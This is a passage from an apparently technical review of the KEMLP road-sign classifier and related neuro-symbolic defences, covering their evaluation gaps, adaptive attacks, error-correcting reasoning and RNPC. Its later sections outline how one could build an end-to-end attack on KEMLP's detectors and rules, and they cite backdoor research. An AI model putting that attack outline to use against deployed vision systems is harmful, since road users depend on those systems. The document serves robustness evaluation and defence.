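Under ordinary fog, the detectors help only if more than a third of all images are foggy. They help the adversarially trained networks more, by up to 37.86 points for contrast, but mostly because those networks perform so poorly when contrast changes. Even after that gain, the network trained with a budget of 32 scored 68.31%, below the 72.43% of the plain network with detectors.

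Gürel and colleagues tried 15 types of corruption but present results only for the three that reduced the plain network's accuracy by more than 10%. This selection is reasonable for a test of robustness, but it leaves out the milder corruptions, where the combination is most likely to hurt accuracy. The plain network makes few errors under those, and the detectors might lower its accuracy slightly, as they do on clean images.

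### How much depends on β

Gürel and colleagues reported each table of results at the β that worked best for it, and they do not describe using the validation images to choose that value. This gives the combination an advantage that the single networks did not have, although the advantage from luck alone is probably small. The same β applies to a whole table, and the largest tables contain 70 attack results each, so β cannot be fitted to chance variation in a single test.

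The larger problem is that choosing β uses information about the attack. The best β was higher for white-box attacks than for substitute attacks. This is expected, because white-box attacks fool the main classifier more often, so it should get less weight. In slides for the 2021 conference where the paper appeared, Gürel and colleagues call KEMLP an "attack-agnostic" pipeline. That description fits the detectors and rules, which stay the same for every attack, but not the weights used for the published tables.

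They also tested the system with β fixed at 0.5 on all 46 attacks and corruptions, using all seven main classifiers, and report that it consistently and significantly outperformed the main classifiers. This is better evidence for a deployed system than the tables, because using a fixed β requires no knowledge of the attack. However, they present these results as charts, without a table of exact figures. Since 0.5 gives the main classifier more weight than 0.8 does, the gains under white-box attacks are probably somewhat smaller than those in the tables.

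The slides also claim improvements of more than 50% in robust accuracy. Gains that large occur where accuracy under attack was lowest before the detectors were added. The stronger JPEG attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained with 7 by 7 patches to 3.65%, and the detectors raised it to 61.39%. For the plain network in the white-box setting, the gains across the ten attacks of this kind range from 17 to 36 points.

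### Missing controls and replications

The comparison at different values of β is the study's only ablation, a test that changes or removes one component to find out what it contributes. Gürel and colleagues did not report results without the permissive rules, the preventive rules, or the border or symbol detectors, so the experiments do not show which of the 24 rules matter.

The experiments also don't establish whether the rules are necessary, since part of the gain could come from the preprocessing alone. One could test this by training a single network to recognise all 12 signs from the extracted border and edges, then averaging its output with the main classifier's. If this did as well as KEMLP, the written knowledge would add little beyond what a network can learn from the same preprocessed images. Comparing KEMLP with an ensemble of 19 ordinary networks would also help separate the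 effect of knowledge from that of having more models.

Gürel and colleagues tried a β of 1, at which the main classifier's output is wrong in every training example, but they published no figures for it. The reasoning layer would have had to rely almost entirely on the detectors, so the result would have come close to measuring the detectors alone.

The tables also give a single figure for each test, with no range from repeated training runs. An accuracy near 72% on 3,888 images could vary by about 1.4 points either way depending on which test images were chosen. Retraining the 19 models could add more variation. This variation hardly matters for a gain of 28 points, but it does for the gains and losses of around one point.

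No independent group appears to have published a replication of the road-sign experiments, although Gürel and colleagues released their code. In the closest later work, Zhang and colleagues also used German road signs to test CARE. But they measured certified accuracy, the share of images that a system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the answer. The 2025 work on probabilistic circuits used a different subset and a different kind of model. Bo Li is an author of both KEMLP and CARE, so even a favourable result for CARE would not independently confirm the KEMLP results.

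## What happens when the attacker targets every part

Gürel and colleagues never attacked KEMLP's detectors directly. The argument that the design should also withstand an attacker who knows about the detectors has four steps:

1. To change the final answer, the attacker has to fool several models with one altered image.
2. The false outputs also have to agree with the rules, or the reasoning layer will correct them.
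3. This is much harder than fooling one network.
4. The system is therefore safer than the main classifier alone.

Testing this argument requires an adaptive attack, one designed against the whole defended system. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with a static attack, whose designer knows the classifier but not the defence. By that definition, the white-box attacks on KEMLP were static.

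### How many models have to fail

The invented weights from the 12-class example show how many models an attacker would have to fool. The main classifier has a weight of 1.5, each permissive rule 2.0 and each preventive rule 1.8. The image shows a real stop sign, and every model the attacker doesn't fool gives the correct output.

| Models the attacker fools | Score for "Stop" | Score for "Speed Limit 50" | Final answer |
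|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 2.0 | −0.3 | Stop |
| Main classifier, permissive octagon detector | 0 | −0.3 | Stop |
| Main classifier, both octagon detectors | −1.8 | −0.3 | Speed Limit 50 |
| Main classifier, red-ring detector, digit reader | 2.0 | 3.5 | Speed Limit 50 |
| Both octagon detectors, red-ring detector | −0.3 | 0 | A sign with a red ring |

With these weights, the attacker has to fool several models, but three of the 19 are enough. In the last row, the main classifier is still right, but the detectors overrule it.

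The attacker might need to defeat only the main classifier and the segmentation step, rather than three separate models. The two octagon detectors use the same border pixels, and all the detectors use GrabCut for segmentation. If the attacker breaks the segmentation so badly that no detector finds anything, the fooled main classifier decides the answer.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* gives a similar count for its attribute-based classifier. If every pair of classes differs in at least d attributes, the robust version can tolerate (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down. On the paper's road-sign subset, where d is 3, the classifier tolerates one wrong attribute, but two might change the answer. On the full German collection, where d is 1, it would tolerate none.

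The paper also proves that, in the ordinary version of this design, an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than the sum of its shifts to the individual attribute probabilities. The probabilistic layer therefore adds no weakness of its own, but the bound guarantees little if the attack can greatly shift the attribute recogniser's outputs.

### Whether the false outputs have to obey the rules

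KEMLP's rules are weighted, so an attack can succeed even if it breaks a rule, as long as the false outputs outweigh the correct ones. In the third row of the table, KEMLP predicts "Speed Limit 50" although no detector has found the red ring that the sign's preventive rule requires.

Strict rules would exclude "Speed Limit 50" in that case, but they can also make an error worse. Teso (2019) constructs an example in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* with pictures of two handwritten digits that must add up to 5. The first is a clear 1, and the second is a 4 that the network can barely recognize. The rule initially raises the probability of the correct pair from about 23% to 90%. Then an attacker alters the first picture so that the network classifies it as a 2. Without the rule, the system would still get the second digit right. With the rule, it gets both digits wrong,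 outputting 2 and 3 with a probability of about 90%.

KEMLP avoids this effect because it never revises the detectors' outputs. But Teso also suggests that knowing the rules could help an attacker find small changes that produce a chosen wrong answer. This concern applies to KEMLP as much as to any other rule-based system.

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested an attack that uses the rules. In one of their experiments, a single network predicts 33 labels for each picture, including seven kinds of animal and properties such as "flies" and "lays eggs". One rule is that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird. They turn a rule of the form "if A and B, then C" into the penalty

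A × B × (1 − C)

where each letter stands for the network's confidence in that label. If the confidences are 0.9 for "flies", 0.8 for "lays eggs" and 0.1 for "bird", the penalty is 0.65. When the weighted sum of all the penalties exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the picture instead of classifying it.

The penalty is a smooth function of the network's outputs, so an attacker can use it too. The knowledge-aware attack minimises

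(score of the true class) − (score of a wrong class) + α × (total penalty)

A larger α puts more weight on satisfying the rules during the attack. The next table compares this attack with attacks that don't take the rules into account, at an L2 budget of 0.5. The attacker has full access to the network in all but the query-only attack. The last column is for a network that was also trained with the rules. Melacci and colleagues count a rejected attack image as a correct answer.

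| Attack | Network alone | With rules and rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 93.2% |
| Targeted gradient attack, ignores the rules | 12.9% | 97.3% |
| Untargeted gradient attack, ignores the rules | 21.9% | 66.6% |
| Knowledge-aware attack | 25.6% | 60.7% |
| Query-only attack | 96.3% | 99.9% |

The rules stop almost all targeted attacks that don't account for them, but the knowledge-aware attack succeeds on about four in ten pictures. Even under that attack, the protected network is much more accurate than the unprotected one.

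The untargeted attack does nearly as well as the knowledge-aware attack without using the rules. On another version of the network it did better, leaving accuracy at 43.3% rather than 49.8%. Melacci and colleagues explain that it finds pictures that the network confidently misclassifies and that happen to satisfy the rules. They saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs where the rules mostly link each class to a broader group. The fooled network often predicted a wrong class together with its matching group.

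Rules of the form "if A, then C" also have a loophole, because they hold whenever A is false. An attacker can satisfy "a cat is an animal" by making the network report neither a cat nor an animal. Melacci and colleagues therefore add a rule that at least one of the main classes must be present. KEMLP's permissive rules have the same loophole, since an octagon no longer counts in favour of "Stop" once an attacker hides it.

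When Melacci and colleagues removed some of the animal rules, accuracy fell under black-box attack, where the attacker didn't know the rules, but there was no clear trend under the knowledge-aware attack. They argue that attackers often won't know the rules. That argument is weak for road signs, because anyone can look up what a stop sign looks like.

KEMLP differs from Melacci and colleagues' system in two ways that could change the result. Its detectors are separate networks that receive different parts of the image, so their errors may be less likely to match by accident. But KEMLP has to output the right sign, while Melacci and colleagues' system is also counted as successful when it refuses to answer.

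### Keeping a whole scene consistent

Object detectors allow another kind of consistency check because the objects in a scene tend to belong together. In *Connecting the Dots* (2020), Li and colleagues train a small network for each class to reconstruct the typical context of its objects. If the network reconstructs a detected object's context poorly, the system reports a possible attack.

Cai and colleagues showed how to evade such checks in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022). Their method lists sets of false labels that could plausibly occur together and estimates which set is most likely to succeed. It then alters the image to produce those labels, without sending the target system any trial images. Against a context-aware defence, it fooled the system significantly more often than attacks that ignored context.

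An attacker could plan for KEMLP in the same way by choosing a wrong sign and then trying to make the detectors report its border and symbol. The attacker would have fewer plans to choose from, because a street scene can have many plausible sets of labels, while a stop sign has only eleven wrong classes in KEMLP, each with a fixed appearance.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports a related result for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that a trigger pattern later causes an error. In four reasoning tasks, the neural part still learned the trigger. The symbolic part could reject a false output that broke the rules, but the system remained vulnerable if the attacker chose one that fit them. These attacks happen during training, so their success rates wouldn't carry over to altered road signs, but the distinction between false outputs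 that fit the rules and those that break them should.

### How much harder several targets are

Fooling several models doesn't require a new kind of attack. An attacker can add up their errors and search for one change that affects them all. He and colleagues did this with the objective

‖x′ − x‖² + c × (sum of J_k(x′))

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. J_k is small when model k gives the output that the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between fooling the models and keeping the change small. They tested three kinds of combined defence, starting from up to 100 correctly classified images in each experiment.

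Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the outputs differ greatly, it flags the image as attacked. Its inventors reported 99.74% accuracy at telling clean images from attacked ones under static attacks.

The "specialists+1" defence has one network for all the classes and two specialists for each class. One specialist learns the classes that attacks most often confuse with that class, and the other learns the remaining classes. For ten digits this makes 21 networks. The system treats low agreement among them as a sign of attack.

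The last defence combines three attack detectors that different groups had developed separately, and raises an alarm if any one of them does.

The attacks by He and colleagues succeeded on every image tested against feature squeezing and specialists+1, and also defeated the combination of three detectors. The table gives the average L2 size of the successful changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

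| Defence | Images | No defence | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three attack detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The defences made the attacker's changes 1.6 to 3.4 times as large. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where a change of 0.18 is equivalent to shifting every number in the image by less than one step out of 255. He and colleagues call the changes on MNIST small too, but a change of 4.76 is equivalent to shifting every pixel by 43 steps, which a person could probably see.

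Colour reduction accounted for much of the added difficulty. On MNIST, it raised the required change to 3.86 by itself. On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone needed a change of 0.945, more than the 0.601 for the combination that included it. The combination is unlikely to be easier to fool than its own component, so the attack on colour reduction probably didn't find the smallest change that would work. All these figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

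He and colleagues also measured how often images that evaded one attack detector evaded the others. Images designed to evade a detector trained on the classifier's inner layers also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Images designed to evade a detector based on the density of the training data evaded the others only 21% and 18% of the time. How often evading one detector means evading another therefore depends on the detectors, and nobody has published such figures for KEMLP's.

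The specialists are the closest match to KEMLP because they have different tasks and the attacker needs their answers to agree. But the specialists all receive the full image, while KEMLP's border and symbol detectors do not, so an attacker might need to change the border and the symbol separately. An L-infinity budget already lets the attacker change every pixel, so separate changes don't use up any more of it. With stickers, they could make the attack more conspicuous.

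Papers disagree about whether larger and more varied ensembles help. *ATHENA* (2020) combines many weak defences, each trained on images altered by a different transformation, and argues that they complement each other as their number and diversity increase. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested a transformation-based ensemble with adaptive attacks and concluded that it was less robust than expected. A review in *Ensemble Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Against Adaptive Attackers* (2024) found it still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

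### Whether extra tasks make a network robust

A similar dispute concerns single networks that perform several tasks, such as labelling every pixel and estimating depth. Mao and colleagues argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that such a network becomes harder to attack as the number of targeted tasks grows. If the tasks' gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel when the attacker averages them. The average of M equally large gradients is about √M times smaller than a single one, so a small change to the input does about half as much damage to the average result with four tasks as with one. Their experiments also suggested that training on several tasks made each one harder to attack.

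In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi and colleagues replied that adding tasks blindly gives a false sense of robustness. They found that only some added tasks help.

The √M argument applies only partly to KEMLP because it concerns an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks, while an attack on KEMLP can succeed with three wrong outputs. The attacker can also ignore detectors that don't affect the two leading classes. However, KEMLP's networks should have less similar gradients than the tasks in a multi-task network, because they don't share inner layers.

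### Attacking steps that have no gradient

Some defences look robust only because their gradients don't help the attacker, as with the thresholds in an edge detector. Researchers call this gradient masking.

If a step in the defence is not differentiable, evaluators can replace it with a smooth approximation, or they can leave it out, attack the simplified system and test the altered images on the real one. If the defence adds random noise, they can average the gradient over many runs.

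Attackers can also rely on queries alone, trying changes and keeping those that move the output in the desired direction. The 2024 review of ensembles describes attacks on tree-based classifiers that needed only the final decisions. Queries may be inefficient against KEMLP because its detectors pass on only yes or no. The final probability stays the same until a change flips one of these outputs, so the attacker would learn nothing from most trial changes. In Melacci and colleagues' experiment, the query-only attack left even the unprotected network at 96.3%, while a gradient attack reduced it to 12.9%. Resisting a query attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness on its own.

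In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more in 2020, although most of those defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, which shows that developers' own attacks can be too weak.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a more recent defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and takes predictions from several of its layers. A step called CrossMax combines these predictions by adjusting the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then using a lower-ranked score for each class, such as the third highest, instead of the average.

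Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that CrossMax and the random noise both masked the gradient, even though the defence had done well against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that many researchers run without adapting it. The defence's gradients had also looked meaningful, since an attack aimed at "cat" produced cat-like features. The team changed its attack step by step, using 100 test images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

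| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made against a version with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also with more averaging and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

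On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop after AutoAttack came from replacing the step that combines the predictions. KEMLP's reasoning layer also combines predictions, and it should be easier to attack than CrossMax because it is already a weighted sum. The steps in KEMLP that are difficult to attack come earlier, in the segmentation and edge detection. The comparison is less informative about KEMLP's detectors, because Ensemble Everything Everywhere uses layers of one network that all perform the same task.

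Evaluators also need to check their attacks. An earlier version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The team now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program. The team also recommends a test in which evaluators retrain the last layer of the defended network so that a harmful change is known to exist near every image. The attack originally used to evaluate the defence found such a change in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

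### The missing attack on KEMLP

No end-to-end attack on KEMLP, or on its successor CARE, appears to be public. The methods above suggest how one could work:

- Replace the detectors' yes-or-no outputs with probabilities, so that the final score changes smoothly.
- Treat the sign's outline as fixed while computing the gradient, and run GrabCut again every few steps.
- Use a smooth approximation of the edge operator.
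- Lower the score for "Stop" relative to the best wrong class, then test the result on the real system.

A second version could target GrabCut by reducing the colour difference between the rim and the background. Neither version needs a new technique, but it is uncertain how well either would work on images as small as KEMLP's.

An attacker could target the rules too. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, point out that fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, makes rules differentiable almost everywhere, so existing attack methods work on them. They use this to search for images that break a rule, such as an image that a network still labels a stop sign even though the network no longer detects an octagon in it. Someone attacking KEMLP could use gradients in the same way to make an image satisfy the rules for the wrong sign.

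Two recent studies test related systems, but neither shows what an optimised attack would do to a system that segments an image and then combines detectors by rules. The 2025 work on probabilistic circuits attacks the attribute recogniser with full knowledge of it, but the attack is designed only to make the attributes wrong, not to make them match a chosen wrong class. *DeepWeave* (2026) combines rules with a neural network to detect intrusions in computer networks, and tests a finite set of changes an attacker could make to the traffic.

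### What defenders can still claim

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. In Melacci and colleagues' experiment, the rules and rejection raised accuracy under the knowledge-aware attack from 25.6% to 60.7%. An attacker with a sticker has to make it work from many distances and angles, and may not be able to make a change three times as large. Claiming this benefit is reasonable as long as the defenders use an adaptive attack to measure how large a change the attacker needs, since a static attack will usually overstate it.

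Detectors can also use information that the attacker can't change. In the *DeepWeave* tests, the rules alone were more robust than any combination with the neural network. They relied mainly on properties such as ports and flags, which the attacker couldn't modify. Combined systems were weaker when the neural network had more control over the result, while one of the more cautious combinations kept 84.7% of its detection performance under attack.

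For road signs, this supports relying on the border detectors when an attacker can put stickers only on the face of the sign, but not when the attacker can edit the whole image and so change everything the detectors receive. A detector that used a different source, such as a map of known signs, would be harder to fool through the camera, but KEMLP has no such detector.

Defenders can also try to prove a limit on the harm an attack can do, instead of testing one attack after another. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) does this for the sensing-reasoning pipeline. Such a guarantee covers every attack within the stated size, including ones nobody has invented yet, but no attack beyond that size.

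## Which errors the rules can repair

The number of detector errors that the rules can repair depends on how many properties distinguish each class from the others. Error-correcting codes use the same principle, adding redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can restore it if some symbols arrive damaged.

### Signs as code words

The table describes four German signs by the same four properties.

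| Sign | Main colour | Shape | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed Limit 20 | white | circle | none | 20 |
| Speed Limit 50 | white | circle | none | 50 |
| Turn Left Ahead | blue | circle | arrow | none |
| Stop | red | octagon | none | STOP |

The Hamming distance between two signs is the number of properties in which they differ. It is 1 between the two speed limit signs, 3 between "Speed Limit 50" and "Stop", and 4 between "Turn Left Ahead" and "Stop".

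A system can repair errors by choosing the class whose properties are closest to the detected ones, where distance is the number of properties that differ. Let d be the smallest distance between any two classes, and suppose that t of the detected properties are wrong. The detected list is then at distance t from the right class and at least d − t from every other class, because each error brings it at most one step closer to another class. The right class is closest whenever t is less than d − t, so the system can always repair up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

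Without "Speed Limit 20", the table has d = 3, so the system can repair any single error. If the colour detector reports white for a stop sign, the detected list differs from the list for "Stop" in one entry and from the list for "Speed Limit 50" in two, so the system still picks "Stop". If the shape detector also reports a circle, the detected list is closer to "Speed Limit 50" and the system gets the sign wrong.

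Two detector errors don't always cause a wrong answer. If the detectors report a white octagon with an arrow and the word STOP, that description is two changes away from "Stop" and three from every other class, so the rules still choose "Stop". Errors do less harm when they match different classes than when they all match the same one, so an attacker who picks a wrong class in advance needs fewer errors.

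With "Speed Limit 20" in the table, d is 1 and the system can't always repair a single error. If the digit reader outputs 20 for a 50 sign, the detected list exactly matches the one for "Speed Limit 20". Rules about colour and shape don't help, because both signs satisfy them.

Detecting errors requires less distance than repairing them. Up to d − 1 errors leave a list that matches no class, so the system can at least raise an alarm. Blanks are easier to handle than false values. The system can still identify the class when any d − 1 properties are marked as missing, because the remaining ones distinguish every pair of classes. A digit reader that outputs nothing for an unreadable sign is therefore safer than one that guesses.

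### How many errors KEMLP can absorb

KEMLP weighs its models' outputs instead of counting them, but the same reasoning explains why an attacker in the earlier example could turn "Stop" into "Speed Limit 50" by fooling three models. With that example's invented weights (1.5 for the main classifier, 2.0 for permissive rules and 1.8 for preventive ones), "Stop" leads by 5.3 if no model errs, and five outputs affect that lead.

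| Error | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| Main classifier outputs "Speed Limit 50" | 3.0 |
| Permissive octagon detector finds no octagon | 2.0 |
| Digit reader outputs 50 | 2.0 |
| Preventive octagon detector finds no octagon | 1.8 |
| Red-ring detector finds a ring | 1.8 |

"Stop" still wins after any two of these errors, which total at most 5.0, but loses after any three, which total at least 5.6. KEMLP behaves here like an unweighted code with a distance of 5, which can repair two errors.

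Only the main classifier and the digit reader can distinguish a 50 sign from a 20 sign, so the ring detectors don't affect which of the two wins. When both components classify a 50 sign correctly, 50 leads by 3.5. If only the main classifier outputs 20, the lead shrinks by 3.0 and the answer is still right. If only the digit reader outputs 20, the score for 50 drops by 2.0 and the score for 20 rises by 2.0, so the answer is wrong even though the main classifier was correct.

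This count assumes that an attacker must fool each output separately. If one change to the border fools both octagon detectors, the effective distance between "Stop" and "Speed Limit 50" is closer to 4 than to 5, and a code with a distance of 4 can repair only one error.

### A classifier built around the distance

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) use the distance between classes to design a classifier. Unlike KEMLP, which corrects a main classifier, theirs identifies the class from attributes alone, so the attributes must be sufficient to distinguish all the classes.

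The first part is an attribute recogniser, with one small neural network for each attribute. The network for colour, for example, assigns a probability to each possible colour. The second part is a probabilistic circuit, which relates the attributes to the classes.

A probabilistic circuit calculates the joint probability of several variables using only sums and products. It starts from probabilities for single variables, multiplies them to combine different variables, and takes weighted sums to combine alternatives. Here is a very small one with invented numbers, in which 60% of signs are stop signs and 40% are speed limits:

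- P(Stop, red, octagon) = 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.98
- P(Speed Limit, red, octagon) = 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.01

Replacing the shape's probability with 1 makes the circuit ignore the shape. A red sign is then a stop sign with probability 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04) = 0.93. This calculation takes two passes through the circuit, one for "Stop and red" and one for "red". A Markov logic network might have to sum over every possible world for the same answer. Chen and Zhao learn the circuit's structure and numbers from labelled examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

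The ordinary version of this design combines its two parts as follows:

P(class | image) = sum over all attribute combinations of P(combination | image) × P(class | combination)

Chen and Zhao call this node-wise integration because each combination counts separately. It is vulnerable to attacks that shift most of the probability to a combination that never occurred in training, such as a blue no-entry sign, because the circuit has little basis for assigning a class to it.

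The robust version, RNPC, uses class-wise integration. Each class has a neighbourhood, which contains its usual combinations and all unusual ones within floor((d − 1)/2) changes of them. RNPC adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in the neighbourhood and treats the total as evidence for the class's usual combinations. The recogniser and the circuit stay the same.

Suppose an attack on a stop sign mainly affects the colour. The recogniser now gives "white" a probability of 0.9 and "red" 0.1. It still gives "octagon" 0.9 and "circle" 0.1, the text "STOP" 0.9 and the text "50" 0.1, and "no symbol" a probability of 1. The possible classes are "Stop", "Speed Limit 50" and "Turn Left Ahead", so d is 3 and each neighbourhood allows one change.

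| Class | Probability of its exact combination | Probability of its neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.081 | 0.828 |
| Speed Limit 50 | 0.009 | 0.172 |
| Turn Left Ahead | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary version puts 91% of the probability on combinations that match no known sign, mostly white octagons with the word STOP, so its answer depends on how the circuit happens to treat them. RNPC assigns these combinations to the nearest sign and outputs "Stop".

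### What the theorems compare

An attack can shift the ordinary version's class probabilities no further than it shifts the attribute probabilities, because the circuit stays fixed and averaging over it can't enlarge a difference between two inputs. Splitting this limit into one shift per attribute also requires the attributes to be independent given the image. Chen and Zhao conclude that robustness depends only on the recogniser, not on the circuit.

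That conclusion is right about the upper limit but too strong about robustness itself. The limit is the same for every circuit, even one that gives every combination the same class probabilities and so never changes its answer. How much an attack affects the answer depends on which combinations lead to the same class. RNPC shows this, since it uses the same recogniser and circuit as the ordinary version but is much more robust in some tests.

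The theorem is consistent with the claim that reasoning adds robustness, but it refutes the stronger claim that rules can make up for any failure of the detectors. If an attack can move the recogniser's output all the way from one sign's attributes to another's, no method of combining those attributes can recover the right class.

A separate theorem compares the two versions. It applies when the recogniser is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, which here means that no attack within the budget can change the probability of an attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, the probability of a whole combination then changes by at most a factor of e^(Kε). Let α = e^(Kε) − 1. The theorem bounds the shift in class probabilities by α for RNPC and by α times half the number of possible combinations for the ordinary version, or 50,000α for five digits.

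This comparison is misleading, because the limit for the ordinary version is far looser than necessary. Under the privacy condition, each combination's probability changes by at most α times its own value. The probabilities add up to 1, so the changes add up to at most α. The theorem measures the shift by total variation distance, which is half that sum, so the ordinary version has a limit of α/2 however many combinations there are. The paper gives an example that supposedly reaches both published limits, but it requires combinations with zero probability to gain probability, which the privacy condition rules out.

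Because both figures are only upper limits, the ordinary version's smaller limit of α/2 doesn't show that it is more robust. But the theorem also gives no reason to prefer RNPC, so the case for RNPC rests on the code argument and the experiments.

### Results on digits, faces and road signs

Chen and Zhao tested RNPC on four datasets built to have a certain distance between classes. In two of them, each image contains several handwritten digits and the task is to give their sum. For images with three digits, Chen and Zhao used only 10 of the 1,000 possible combinations, chosen so that any two classes differ in every digit. The third dataset contains synthetic faces with eight attributes, such as hair colour and glasses, and the fourth is a subset of German road signs.

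| Dataset | Attributes | Smallest distance | Repairable errors | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RNPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Five digits | 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| Faces | 8 | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Road signs | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

RNPC loses almost no clean accuracy on these datasets. It is also faster than the ordinary version because it queries the circuit only for the usual combinations. On the five-digit task, it took 8.57 seconds, compared with 16.52 seconds for the ordinary version.

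The attacker had full access to the recogniser and usually tried to change one attribute. With five digits and an L-infinity budget of 0.11 (about 28 out of 255), the ordinary version's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. With an L2 budget of 11, the ordinary version fell below 60% and RNPC again stayed above 80%. Both versions withstood these attacks better than two other classifiers that predict concepts first and then the class. A third attack left RNPC close to 100%, but this is weaker evidence because the attack ran for only 10 steps.

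RNPC's lead over the best alternative tended to shrink when the attack targeted more digits than the code can repair, roughly as the code argument predicts. The lead was up to 45 points when the attack targeted one of three digits, and up to 37 points when it targeted two of five.

Chen and Zhao also varied the size of the neighbourhoods on the five-digit task. Accuracy under attack was highest when neighbourhoods allowed two changes, the value that the distance implies, and lower when they allowed fewer or more. With five changes allowed, every neighbourhood contained every combination. RNPC then gave the same answer to every image, so attacks had no effect, but its accuracy was only 29.9%.

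RNPC did no better than the ordinary version on faces, where both were already robust, or on road signs. The road-sign result matters more here because an attack on one attribute also caused many errors in the others, and the code can repair only one error. In the training images, for instance, diamond-shaped signs were always white, so the colour network could have learned to recognise "white" partly from the shape. A change that disrupts shape recognition could then disrupt colour recognition too.

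Training the recogniser on attacks against randomly chosen attributes reduced this effect and made both versions more robust. KEMLP's preprocessing may also reduce the effect, since a network that receives only the border can't use the symbol as a clue.

Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance between classes either by adding new attributes, which requires more labelling, or by listing an existing attribute more than once. Repeating an attribute increases the nominal distance, but if both copies come from the same network, one error makes both wrong. Repetition would help only if separate detectors measured the attribute in different ways.

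### Rules that are wrong or missing

Even with accurate detectors, the system can fail if the rules don't fit the sign. A Japanese stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, the same shape as a German yield sign. Suppose KEMLP's main classifier has learned to recognise it. With the invented weights, "Stop" gains 1.5 from the main classifier and loses 1.8 for the missing octagon, which leaves −0.3. "Yield" gains 2.0 for the triangle, so the system outputs "Yield" even though the main classifier and the detectors were all correct.

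Weights allow for exceptions, but a rule with rare exceptions will still have a large weight. Suppose 1 in 100 stop signs lacks an octagonal outline, perhaps because of damage or snow, and 99 in 100 other signs lack one. A missing octagon then counts ln 99 = 4.6 against "Stop". The main classifier's weight was 4.5 in the 12-class calculation with β = 0.1, so this rule alone would narrowly outweigh the classifier's correct answer on every stop sign without a visible octagon.

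RNPC allows a class to have several descriptions, so developers can add known exceptions as alternatives. But each addition may bring two classes closer together. By the four properties in the first table, an octagonal stop sign differs from a white, textless yield sign in colour, shape and text, while a triangular stop sign differs only in colour and text. Adding the triangular sign therefore reduces the distance between the classes from 3 to 2, and the system can no longer repair every error in a single property between them.

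Missing rules can let a detector's mistake override a correct classification. Suppose a developer adds "Speed Limit 70" to KEMLP's classes without writing any rules for it. Only the main classifier can support the new class, with a weight of 1.5. If the digit reader, which can output only 20, 50 or 120, reads the 70 as a 20, "Speed Limit 20" gains a weight of 2.0 and wins.

The new class can also be chosen wrongly. If the segmentation fails and no detector finds anything, every class with a preventive rule loses 1.8 from its score. A correct label from the main classifier then scores −0.3, while the new class, which has no rules, scores 0. The learned biases might offset this, but only if the training examples include such failures.

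### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system can also satisfy correct rules while misidentifying concepts, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the rule is that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the training labels give only the right action. A network could report a pedestrian whenever the light is red, and a red light whenever someone is crossing. Training would not penalise this mistake because every action would be correct. The mistake would matter once another rule treated the two differently, for example by requiring the car to wait for green at a red light.

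The danger is greatest when developers train the concept networks only through the final answer. Gürel and colleagues avoid this by training each detector on labels for its own property, but a narrower version of the problem remains. Only one of the 12 kinds of sign, the stop sign, is octagonal, so the octagon detector could instead learn another feature that distinguishes the stop sign's border, such as its colour. It would then pass ordinary tests, but a change of colour could cause an error even if the outline stayed intact.

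Reasoning shortcuts also make explanations less reliable. A person reading that the car stopped for a pedestrian would find the rule sensible and the action correct, and might never check that the picture shows a pedestrian.

### Backdoors and reachable answers

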